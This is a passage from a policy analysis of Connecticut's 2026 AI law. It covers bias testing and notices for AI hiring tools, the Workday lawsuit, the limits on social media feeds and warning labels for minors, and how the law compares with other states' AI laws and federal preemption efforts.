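The models released in 2024 or later either showed no statistically significant gap between white-sounding and Black-sounding names or favored Black-sounding names by up to 3 points. Similarly, the 2023 model favored men, while most of the later ones favored women. A preference in either direction can be illegal discrimination. The results also show why the Act is right to mention how recent a test is, since a vendor's new model may have a different bias from the one it replaces.

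This experiment tested general models with a simple instruction, not the products that employers buy. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined real recommendations from one vendor, pymetrics, which assesses applicants through games. The data came from 156 employers. On average, the algorithms recommended 58% of applicants for a position, but about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even though the vendor tries to remove bias from each model and the games do not openly use demographic information.

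Many employers buy tools from the same few vendors. If one vendor's program undervalues a certain kind of applicant, those applicants may be rejected by many companies, whereas a biased recruiter affects hiring at only one.

Some biases are not based on membership in a protected group. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favor résumés they generated over ones written by people, even when the quality is the same, with a bias of 67% to 82% across major models. An applicant who wrote her own résumé could lose to one who used the same model as the employer, and sections 13 and 14 would not help her unless the preference also disadvantaged a protected group.

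### New York City's audits and notices

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use a covered hiring or promotion tool to have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Violations can cost up to $1,500 per day.

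Few employers have visibly complied. A study described in Consumer Reports' *New Research* checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%). By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

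These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and outsiders cannot check. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the resulting silence "null compliance". Connecticut's test is broader, because a score can change the outcome without being the most important factor, but employers will still be the first to judge whether they meet it.

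Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The researchers in the Consumer Reports account suggested that lawyers may consider it safer to ignore the law than to publish evidence that rejected applicants could use in court. Connecticut avoids this problem by not requiring publication, so an employer can test a tool, fix it and keep the results private unless there is a complaint.

The published audits were often of little use. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 of them and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, which is allowed because Local Law 144 sets no passing score. In 83% of the audits, the employer or vendor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In the extreme case where all of those applicants belonged to one group, as many as 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a more realistic assumption, the figure fell to 28%. One audit used randomly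 generated scores, so it did not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

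Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to look routinely for unreported violations. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations.

Connecticut could easily repeat this mistake, since few people will complain about a missing notice for a tool they don't know about. Researchers will also find it harder to measure compliance than in New York, because Connecticut requires employers to notify individuals but not to post anything publicly. The Attorney General could instead submit test job applications, or ask large vendors which Connecticut employers use their products and then check those employers' notices.

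### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California shows how a written notice could help rejected applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants who were Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday argues that its customers make the decisions, so the case could also determine when a software vendor is responsible for discrimination.

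In July 2024, the federal court ruled that Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which would make it subject to federal discrimination law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024). In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as low. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

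On June 22, 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. That law can make Workday directly liable for its own conduct, even if its customers are not liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Lin refused to limit those claims to people or jobs in California, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools there (Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). A Connecticut applicant might therefore be able to sue a California vendor under California law. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff.

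Workday asked Lin on November 10 to break up the age group and to reject larger classes that might include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, because each employer chooses which features to turn on. Workday also says that plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used the disputed features as from nearly 500 that did not. Lin has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027, and no court has decided whether the tools discriminated.

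Connecticut's notice would help with the first argument by giving each applicant written evidence of which product the employer used and what type of data it assessed. The notice would not prove that the tool ranked her low or treated her group unfairly.

Connecticut has not settled whether vendors are liable. The amended clause in section 13 applies to employers, including when they act through an agent. Another clause in the same law prohibits "any person" from aiding discrimination, and an applicant could try to use it against a vendor.

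### Illinois and California

Illinois has had a stricter rule on discrimination since January 1, 2026. An employer there violates the state's Human Rights Act if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. The employer also may not use zip codes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic, and it must notify workers that it uses AI. Workers can bring complaints themselves. The rule resembles the one in Connecticut's April committee bill.

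One of California's two sets of rules, its civil rights regulations, has applied discrimination law to automated tools since October 2025 and requires employers to keep the tools' data for four years. Connecticut's wording on anti-bias testing closely resembles California's, but it mentions only evidence of tests and similar efforts, while California also makes "the lack of evidence" of testing relevant. An employer that never tested its tool may therefore face less criticism in a complaint in Connecticut than in California.

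California's privacy regulations add rights for individuals from January 1, 2027. Covered businesses must give notice before using a tool for an employment decision, explain on request how it reached its result, and let people opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human reviewer. These rules apply only to tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, a narrower group than Connecticut's act covers.

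| | Connecticut | New York City | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a tool is in use | From October 2027 | Yes | Yes | From January 2027 |
| Bias testing | Voluntary, but may count as evidence | Independent audit every year | Not required | Voluntary, but may count as evidence |
| Explanation of the result | No | No | No | On request, from January 2027 |
| Human review | No | No | No | In some cases, from January 2027 |

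Sections 7 to 12 as enacted contain no rights to an explanation, correction of data or human review, although Moore & Van Allen groups Connecticut with California and Colorado's revised law as emphasizing all three.

### Is disclosure enough?

A notice gives an applicant very little power. She can let the tool assess her or withdraw her application, which someone who needs a job rarely wants to do. She learns that RankFit compares work histories, but not that it misread the dates on her résumé and recorded a five-year gap. She could fix that kind of mistake if she had a right to learn the main reasons for a decision and correct wrong data. The committee's April bill included the right to learn the main reasons and a narrower right to correct data.

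Employers can fairly reply that giving reasons costs more than giving notice. The insurer could put one notice on its application page, but it might have to prepare 300 explanations for the people RankFit ranked too low. Software can generate these explanations cheaply, but they might be too general ("other candidates had more relevant experience") to help anyone find an error.

The evidence for human review is mixed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI that had racial preferences. They followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was only moderately biased. A reviewer who has already seen the score may simply accept it.

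Reviewers can still make a tool's results fairer. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699 on a scale of fairness between women and men, where higher is fairer, while the candidates that recruiters selected from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without recommendations scored slightly higher, at 0.813. How much reviewers help probably depends largely on whether they have time to read the application and the authority to change the result.

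Simple disclosure is a defensible start, particularly for small employers. But removing the right to be given reasons was a mistake, because even short reasons could expose obvious errors. A general right to human review would have been harder to justify, because it would cost more and the reviewer might only repeat the software's choice.

Checking a tool for bias against a group requires data on all the applicants, but sections 7 to 14 do not require employers to keep a tool's scores. Connecticut could have copied California's four-year rule at little cost. Under that rule, the insurer would still have RankFit's rankings when the commission asked for them.

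## Social media feeds and warning labels for minors, from January 2028

From January 1, 2028, section 39 of the Act will limit how social media platforms choose posts for users under 18 and require the platforms to display a health warning. Some new protections for minors under the state's data privacy law have applied since July 1, 2026, according to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General to Big Tech*.

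Section 39 does not mention artificial intelligence. It came from Governor Lamont's House Bill 5037, which has an identical provision, according to a staff analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The 2025 forerunner of Lamont's bill carried out the Attorney General's recommendations, according to its title in the Office of Legislative Research analysis. In 2024, Attorney General William Tong was one of 42 attorneys general who asked Congress to require a warning label, WSHU (2026) reported.

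### Which platforms are covered

The section covers any website or app that recommends, selects or ranks its users' posts as a significant part of its service. It excludes government bodies, some school tools, and platforms that mainly help people sell goods. LinkedIn, which accepts users aged 16 and over, asked for an exemption for career sites but did not get one.

The act also covers small platforms. The enacted definition of a covered platform does not require a personalized feed, although the staff analysis describes covered platforms as having one. A hobby forum that shows everyone the same list of posts, ranked by votes, would therefore have to display the warning and publish a yearly report, even though the rules on personalized feeds would not affect it.

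### Personalized feeds

A personalized feed uses information about the user or her device, such as which videos she has watched. A platform may show her a personalized feed if it has used "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" methods to determine that she is not a minor. If she is a minor, the platform needs verifiable consent from a parent or guardian. Section 39 does not require parental consent to open an account.

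Platforms may still choose posts for a minor without consent in several ways, including:

- showing posts from accounts or groups she follows, if she has asked for them;
- answering a specific search;
- delivering private messages;
- playing the next item in an existing series by the same author;
- following her privacy or accessibility settings;
- using information that is not persistently linked to her or her device and does not concern her past interactions with other users' posts.

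For example, a 15-year-old could see posts from her friends and her football club and search for last night's goals. Without a parent's consent, the app could not show her a stream of videos chosen because she had watched similar ones.

If a platform has used reasonable methods and still cannot determine a user's age, it must presume that she is an adult under the feed rule until it learns that she is a minor. This presumption does not apply to the warning, which the platform must show to everyone it has not reasonably determined to be an adult.

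| User | Personalized feed | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Platform has determined that she is an adult | Allowed | No |
| Platform cannot determine her age | Allowed | Yes |
| Minor with a parent's consent | One hour a day by default | Yes |
| Minor without consent | Not allowed | Yes |

In a letter asking Lamont to veto the bill, the technology trade group NetChoice (2026) wrote that section 39 effectively bans personalized feeds for anyone a platform cannot confirm is an adult. That overlooks the presumption, which lets adults keep their feeds if reasonable checks are inconclusive, and also benefits teenagers who get past the checks. The Family Institute of Connecticut Action asked legislators to reverse the presumption for users whose age is unknown.

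The presumption also does not extend to the rules on notifications and default settings. If a platform cannot determine a 14-year-old's age and notifies her of a recommended video at 10 p.m., the notification appears to break the section as written, even though showing her the feed is lawful. The safest course is to stop sending recommendations at night to everyone whose age is unknown.

After checking a user's age or obtaining consent, platforms must immediately delete the information they collected for that purpose, unless another law requires them to keep it. They also may not charge more or offer a worse service because of the feed rule, except where compliance makes this necessary.

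### Default settings for minors

Platforms must apply four default settings to minors' accounts:

1. The minor can use a personalized feed for no more than one hour a day.
2. She receives no notifications about recommended posts between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern time.
3. Only users connected to her can view or respond to her posts, or exchange messages with her.
4. She cannot see content that the platform considers a violation of its own standards.

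The one-hour limit applies only after a parent has consented to the feed, and it covers only the feed. When the hour is over, the minor can still read friends' posts and send messages.

The rule bars apps from sending minors nighttime notifications about personalized recommendations only, so an app can still alert a teenager at midnight that a friend has sent her a message. The Connecticut Governor's Office described the rule more broadly, announcing that apps could not send minors notifications at night.

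The effect of the third setting depends on what "connected" means, which the section does not define. On a platform where anyone can follow anyone, a stranger might count as connected to a minor just by following her. The fourth setting will probably change little, since platforms already try to remove content that breaks their rules. It would also filter less on platforms with looser standards.

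The act is not entirely clear about who can change these settings. The governor's office says parents can modify or remove all of them. The text lets a parent change the notification hours and daily limit, but it provides no way to turn off the content filter. It also lets a parent require the restricted contact setting, which would be unnecessary if minors could not turn that setting off themselves. Still, the better reading is that minors cannot change the defaults alone, because platforms must apply them "unless otherwise required" by a parent, and because a teenager could otherwise easily remove the one-hour limit.

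### The warning and the yearly report

The warning states that, according to the Surgeon General, social media may benefit some young users but "is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe" for them. The text must be black on a white background with a black border.

| When it appears | Minimum size | Minimum time | Can the user close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use each day | 75% of the screen or window | 30 seconds | No |
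| After three hours of use that day, and every further hour | 25% | 10 seconds | Yes |

A teenager who uses one app for five hours on a Saturday would see the warning at the start and again after three, four and five hours. Each app she used would show its own warnings. The first warning of the day, at 30 seconds, would add up to about three hours a year on each app she used daily. Blake Stacey, who runs a small nonprofit platform, told the General Law Committee that requiring users to click an "X" to close the warning would discriminate against blind people.

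By March 1 each year, starting in 2028, every platform must publish its number of Connecticut users, the shares with parental consent and with the default settings on, and the average time users spend on it per day by age and hour. The first report will cover 2027, before any of the rules apply. Its consent figures will be of little use, but its usage figures could provide a baseline for judging whether the rules reduce the time users spend. Platforms that did not know their users' ages in 2027 may be unable to provide a reliable breakdown by age.

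### Evidence on feeds, time limits and warnings

Supporters gave legislators mostly indirect evidence. John Murphy, a professor at the University of Connecticut, cited studies showing that anxiety, depression and compulsive use had risen along with social media use on smartphones. That correlation does not show that social media caused the increase. Dr. Robert Keder, a pediatrician at Connecticut Children's, cited studies in which minors said that notifications, algorithmic feeds and infinite scrolling kept them online longer. These studies are more relevant because section 39 restricts two of the features, but they do not show that minors would be healthier without them.

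The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, argued that algorithms also keep inappropriate content away from teenagers and help them find community. The section partly addresses the first concern by letting platforms restrict objectionable content and requiring a filter for minors. The second is harder to address, because a lonely teenager may not know which accounts to follow or what to search for.

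There is less evidence for the time limit and the warning. The committee's summary of the testimony describes no experiment with either. The advocacy group Connecticut Voices for Children compared them to the 1965 restrictions on the tobacco industry, while one opponent called warning labels ineffective. Committee staff thought another group's testimony in favor of the bill contained AI-generated citations.

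In August 2026 Meta reached a $17 billion settlement with states over teenagers' addiction to social media, cutting a trial short, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado will get nearly $615M as Meta reaches $17B settlement with states* (2026). The trial might have tested some of the evidence on harm.

### Lawsuits over warning labels

The warning is the part of section 39 most likely to fail in court. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from forcing private speakers to deliver its message. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer*, courts are more lenient about commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". NetChoice argues that Connecticut's warning does not qualify because scientists still disagree about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health.

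The wording is more careful than this suggests, because "associated with" does not mean "causes". But many users will take the warning to mean that the app is harmful. Its size is also a problem. NetChoice cites a 2019 appeals court decision against San Francisco's warning for sugary drinks, which had to fill 20% of an advertisement. Connecticut would have to explain why its warning needs 75% of a screen for 30 seconds when a smaller one could contain the same words.

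A federal judge has already blocked a similar Colorado law, which would have required platforms, from January 1, 2026, to tell minors about social media's effects on health. Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado issued a preliminary injunction in *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025) on November 6, 2025. The court declined to use a more lenient test, as Goldman explains in *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* (2025). It applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and found that Colorado's law probably failed.

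Colorado appealed, arguing that the law required "factual, research-based information" about companies' own products (MediaPost, *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 18 attorneys general supported the state (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado*, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups sided with NetChoice, calling the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026). WLF, a legal foundation that filed a brief against the law, reports in *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) that Colorado dropped its appeal on December 2, 2026, but this is unconfirmed. If it is correct, the injunction stands and the appeals court will not rule on it.

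NetChoice sued New York over its warning label law on November 13, 2026, as Foster announced in *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026). The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like Connecticut's, it requires the warning unless a platform reasonably determines that the user is not a minor, according to *Tech group challenges New York’s social media warning law* (2026). Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice relies on the Colorado injunction.

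The New York case matters most for Connecticut because both states are in the Second Circuit. A decision by that appeals court would bind federal judges in Connecticut, while the Colorado injunction does not.

### Lawsuits over feeds and age checks

The feed rule has better prospects. NetChoice relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected expression. But the Court left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond solely to users' behavior. States argue that they are regulating a product feature that keeps children online, and that children can still find the same posts by searching for them or following the accounts that post them.

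California's Senate Bill 976 is the best legal test of such feed rules so far. It prohibits companies from knowingly giving minors an addictive feed without parental consent, according to Courthouse News' *Tech lobbyists sue Calif. attorney general over law protecting kids*. NetChoice sued in November 2024. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block the feed rules because NetChoice could not challenge them on its members' behalf. The court therefore did not decide whether the feeds were protected speech, but it did rule against a separate provision on displaying "like" counts. A federal judge again refused to block the feed rules in August 2026.

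NetChoice filed a second New York suit on November 23, 2026, against the state's SAFE for Kids Act. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) explains that platforms must confirm that a user is at least 18 or get a parent's consent before showing a restricted feed. They also need a parent's consent to send minors notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The rules are due to take effect on January 25, 2027.

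The suit also challenges age checks, which NetChoice says burden adults who want to keep their feeds. New York replies that platforms must offer a method that does not require government identification and must limit their use of the data. Connecticut could add that its law presumes users of unknown age are adults. But section 39 does not specify which methods of checking age are acceptable, so a cautious platform might demand identification from everyone.

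Courts have become more receptive to age checks. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in June 2025 and two months later let Mississippi enforce a social media law while NetChoice's challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). The Texas decision gives Connecticut only limited support, because most social media posts, unlike pornography, are lawful for minors to see. In its May 2026 letter, NetChoice cited an injunction against Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media, but the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio the next month, according to Masnick and Gellis of the website Techdirt.

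Age checks can also lead platforms to leave a state. After the Supreme Court's order, Bluesky and Nextdoor announced that they would block users in Mississippi. Small platforms might do the same in Connecticut.

How courts would rule on the one-hour limit is harder to predict. On February 27, 2026, a federal court blocked a Virginia law that set daily limits on minors' use of social media, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time‑limit law for minors blocked* (2026). Connecticut's limit is easier to defend because it applies only to personalized feeds, leaving teenagers free to use the rest of the app.

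| Law | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Warnings | Blocked in November 2025; appeal reportedly dropped |
| Minnesota | Warnings | NetChoice sued in April 2026 |
| New York, S4505 | Warnings | NetChoice sued on November 13, 2026 |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Feeds and notifications | NetChoice sued on November 23, 2026 |
| California, SB 976 | Feeds | Judge again refused to block the feed rules in August 2026 |
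| Virginia, SB 854 | Daily time limits | Blocked in February 2026 |

If a court struck down the warning requirement, the feed rules could survive, because Connecticut law presumes that the valid parts of an act remain in force.

No lawsuit over section 39 was known by early December 2026, and NetChoice's website listed no cases against Connecticut in mid-November. The group filed its New York suits seven and nine weeks before the rules they challenged were due to start. If it follows the same pattern, it will sue Connecticut in late 2027.

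## The law among other states' AI laws and under federal pressure

Connecticut passed its law in 2026, when lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* (2026) by Engine, a group that speaks for startups. Few of the bills passed. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The full-year total will be higher because California and several other states were still in session.

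These counts depend on what each researcher includes. For all of 2025, Brennen's center at New York University counted 159 new AI laws, while MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 out of 1,208 bills. Counts of bills that affect private companies differ even more. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a count of 589 such bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found 210.

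### How states have divided up the subject

States have tried three ways of regulating AI. In 2024, Colorado passed one broad law on the risk of discrimination, the approach Senator Maroney took in his first two bills. That approach has since lost most of its support. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Brennen describes 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. New York's Senate passed a broad bill in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly in June.

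California and New York have mostly passed a separate law for each subject, such as frontier models or companion chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists employers, advertisers, online platforms, health care providers and attorneys among those affected by the bills California's legislature passed that year.

Connecticut put many narrow duties into one law. For a business, this differs little from California's approach, since a chatbot company has to find the rules on chatbots either way. Combining the duties mattered more for getting the law passed, because it helped win over Governor Lamont.

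### Colorado's 2024 law

Like Maroney's 2024 bill, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, along with risk management programs and impact assessments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls it the broadest law any state had enacted on the use of AI in such decisions.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, with a starting date of February 1, 2026. Legislators met in a special session in August 2025 to revise it but agreed only to delay it until June 30, 2026 (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). In 2026 Polis proposed replacing it. DU CAID (2026), which tracks the state's AI bills, called the fate of that proposal the defining question of the year's session.

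On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, arguing that the state's law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* explains that the equal protection argument concerned an exemption for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was permitting some discrimination while punishing the rest.

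On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on xAI's side. It objected to the same exemption and to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact. In its complaint, the department argued that deployers would adjust their systems by race or sex whenever the results differed between groups, even if no court had found discrimination. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 executive order.

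Three days later, with no objection from Colorado, a magistrate judge temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing the law. On May 14, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law. No court had ruled on whether the 2024 law was constitutional.

The lawsuit probably hastened the replacement of Colorado's law but was not the only cause, since Polis and many legislators already wanted changes. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the efforts to replace the law only partly to federal pressure. Connecticut might have faced a similar lawsuit if it had passed Maroney's 2024 bill, whose definition of algorithmic discrimination also exempted efforts to increase diversity.

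### What replaced it

The new Colorado law starts on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the yearly impact assessments. Pozza, Scott and Lerman (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*, describe what remains. The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about Colorado consumers in areas such as education, employment and health care. A deployer must:

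- notify people that it uses AI in the decision;
- disclose how the tool affects outcomes;
- let people seek a correction or human review;
- keep records of the tool's outputs;
- have a policy for helping people who receive an adverse decision.

Developers must supply documentation to deployers and keep records of changes to their tools.

Even after Colorado scaled back its law, its hiring rules are stronger than Connecticut's. A rejected applicant in Colorado can seek human review, while Connecticut's enacted text requires only a notice beforehand. The April draft of Connecticut's bill also included a duty to give reasons for an adverse decision. The enacted text omits it, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists it as part of the Act. Colorado's law also applies to important decisions outside employment, but Connecticut's Act covers subjects that Colorado's law leaves out, including AI companions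 and AI-made media.

Each state's attorney general enforces its law. Colorado's attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation is recurring. Connecticut's may offer 60 days for violations of the employment notice rules, but only those that occur by the end of 2027.

Colorado's attorney general may not be able to enforce the new law at first. The April order also covers any replacement enacted in the same session, and it bars the state from enforcing the law against violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days to file that request after Colorado finishes its rules. If the state finished them on January 1, xAI filed on January 29 and the court ruled two months later, the state could not act on violations that occurred before about April 12. The case was still open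 in mid-November, and its docket showed no change to the order.

### Texas and Utah

Texas and Utah, both Republican states, have chosen lighter rules than either Colorado or Connecticut.

| | Colorado, new law | Connecticut | Texas | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2027 | In stages, from May 2026 to January 2028 | January 1, 2026 | May 1, 2024 |
| Main subject | Tools that influence important decisions | Companions, hiring tools, AI-made media, social media and other uses | AI built or used for harmful purposes | Generative AI that talks with consumers |
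| Main requirement | Notice, records, and a chance of correction or human review | Notices and safeguards that vary by use | Not to build or use AI for prohibited purposes | Disclosure that it is AI, in some situations |
| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General, for most parts | Attorney General | State consumer protection division |

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits building or using AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. A difference in outcomes between groups is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. A Texas employer whose résumé program rejects women more often than men has not broken the act unless the employer meant to discriminate. The act gives companies 60 days to correct violations. It also created a regulatory sandbox, while Connecticut has only begun to plan one.

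Utah's AI Policy Act, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose that a customer is talking to generative AI if the customer clearly asks. In some high-risk conversations, licensed professionals such as doctors must disclose it without being asked. The act also stops a company from blaming its software for violations of consumer protection law, much as Connecticut's rule does for employment discrimination. Utah also has a "learning laboratory" in which companies can test AI under relaxed rules. The first draft of Senate Bill 5 used the same name for its proposed program.

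### An example: one hiring tool in two states

Suppose the Hartford insurer in the earlier example also uses RankFit, an invented program that ranks résumés, to hire claims adjusters in Denver. In early 2028 each office receives 400 applications, and the ranking rules out 300 of them.

| | Denver | Hartford |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ranking | Notice that the insurer uses an automated tool | Notice with the six items in section 10 |
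| After a rejection | Information on how RankFit affected the result, and a chance to seek correction or human review | No explanation, correction or review required by the enacted text |
| RankFit's rankings | The insurer must keep them | No duty to keep them under sections 7 to 14 |
| If the notice is missing | State must usually allow 60 days to correct the violation | State may sue at once |

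The insurer can write one notice for both offices by taking Connecticut's six items and adding whatever Colorado's rules require. If one in twenty of the 300 rejected applicants in Denver asks for human review, a recruiter has 15 résumés to read, which takes five hours at 20 minutes each. The insurer could offer Hartford applicants the same review for another five hours of work.

The two laws differ but do not conflict, since the insurer can obey both by following the stricter rule on each point. Its main extra cost would probably be legal advice, because a lawyer has to compare the two definitions of a covered tool, check Colorado's rules when they appear, and decide which applicants each law protects.

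It could be difficult to determine which applicants each law protects. Colorado's law concerns decisions about Colorado consumers, while Connecticut's notice is for applicants for employment in Connecticut. A Denver resident who applies for a job in Hartford may therefore have rights under both laws, while a Hartford resident who applies for a job in Denver may have none under either if a "Colorado consumer" must live in Colorado.

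### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, before Connecticut's 2026 session began. It uses lawsuits, publicity and money to discourage state AI laws:

1. The attorney general must form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them.
2. The Commerce Department must publish a list of state laws it considers onerous.
3. States with onerous laws lose access to part of a federal broadband program, and other agencies may attach similar conditions to their grants.
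4. White House officials must propose a federal law that would preempt state AI laws.

The order exempts state laws on child safety and data center infrastructure from the proposed preemption. The White House has also said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026), an Associated Press story from June. The story found no sign that the administration had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money, but it overlooks the Justice Department's part in the Colorado case two months earlier.

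It is unconfirmed whether the Commerce Department published its list. The order's deadline was in March 2026, so a list issued on time could not have included Connecticut's Act, which passed in May.

The broadband condition applies only to "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Connecticut has little to lose, because the program allotted it only about $144 million in total in 2023. According to Brennen, states that had passed AI laws by July 2026 averaged $742 million, and the other states averaged $921 million. This gap is poor evidence that the threat made states with more money at risk more cautious, because Brennen calculates that it reverses once California joins the first group, as it since has.

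There is better evidence that federal pressure has influenced what states regulate. By July, 29 states had passed AI laws, compared with 39 a year earlier, and more of the laws concerned child safety and data centers. Brennen points out that both subjects would have attracted attention without the order.

### Why the order cannot displace Connecticut's law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it can override a state law only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power to do so. No statute gives the president a general power to cancel state AI laws.

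Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued since the week of the signing that the president lacks this authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows the dispute through November. The order's design supports Butler's argument, since it directs officials to sue states and ask Congress for a law, steps that would be unnecessary if the order itself could displace state laws.

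Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations that Congress has authorized. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. This is weaker than a regulation because it sets out the agency's view of the law, which courts do not have to adopt. Under the proposed statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

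Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would be hard to apply to most of Connecticut's Act. The theory concerns state laws that would make AI systems give inaccurate or deceptive answers. Telling applicants that a program will rank them, or telling users that a chatbot is not human, does not make an AI system's answers less accurate.

### What a court could do

Opponents could ask a court to block the law as unconstitutional, for example by arguing that it interferes too much with interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. States generally may not favor local businesses over those from elsewhere, and courts can strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

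This argument would be hard to win against Connecticut. The Act treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies behave elsewhere.

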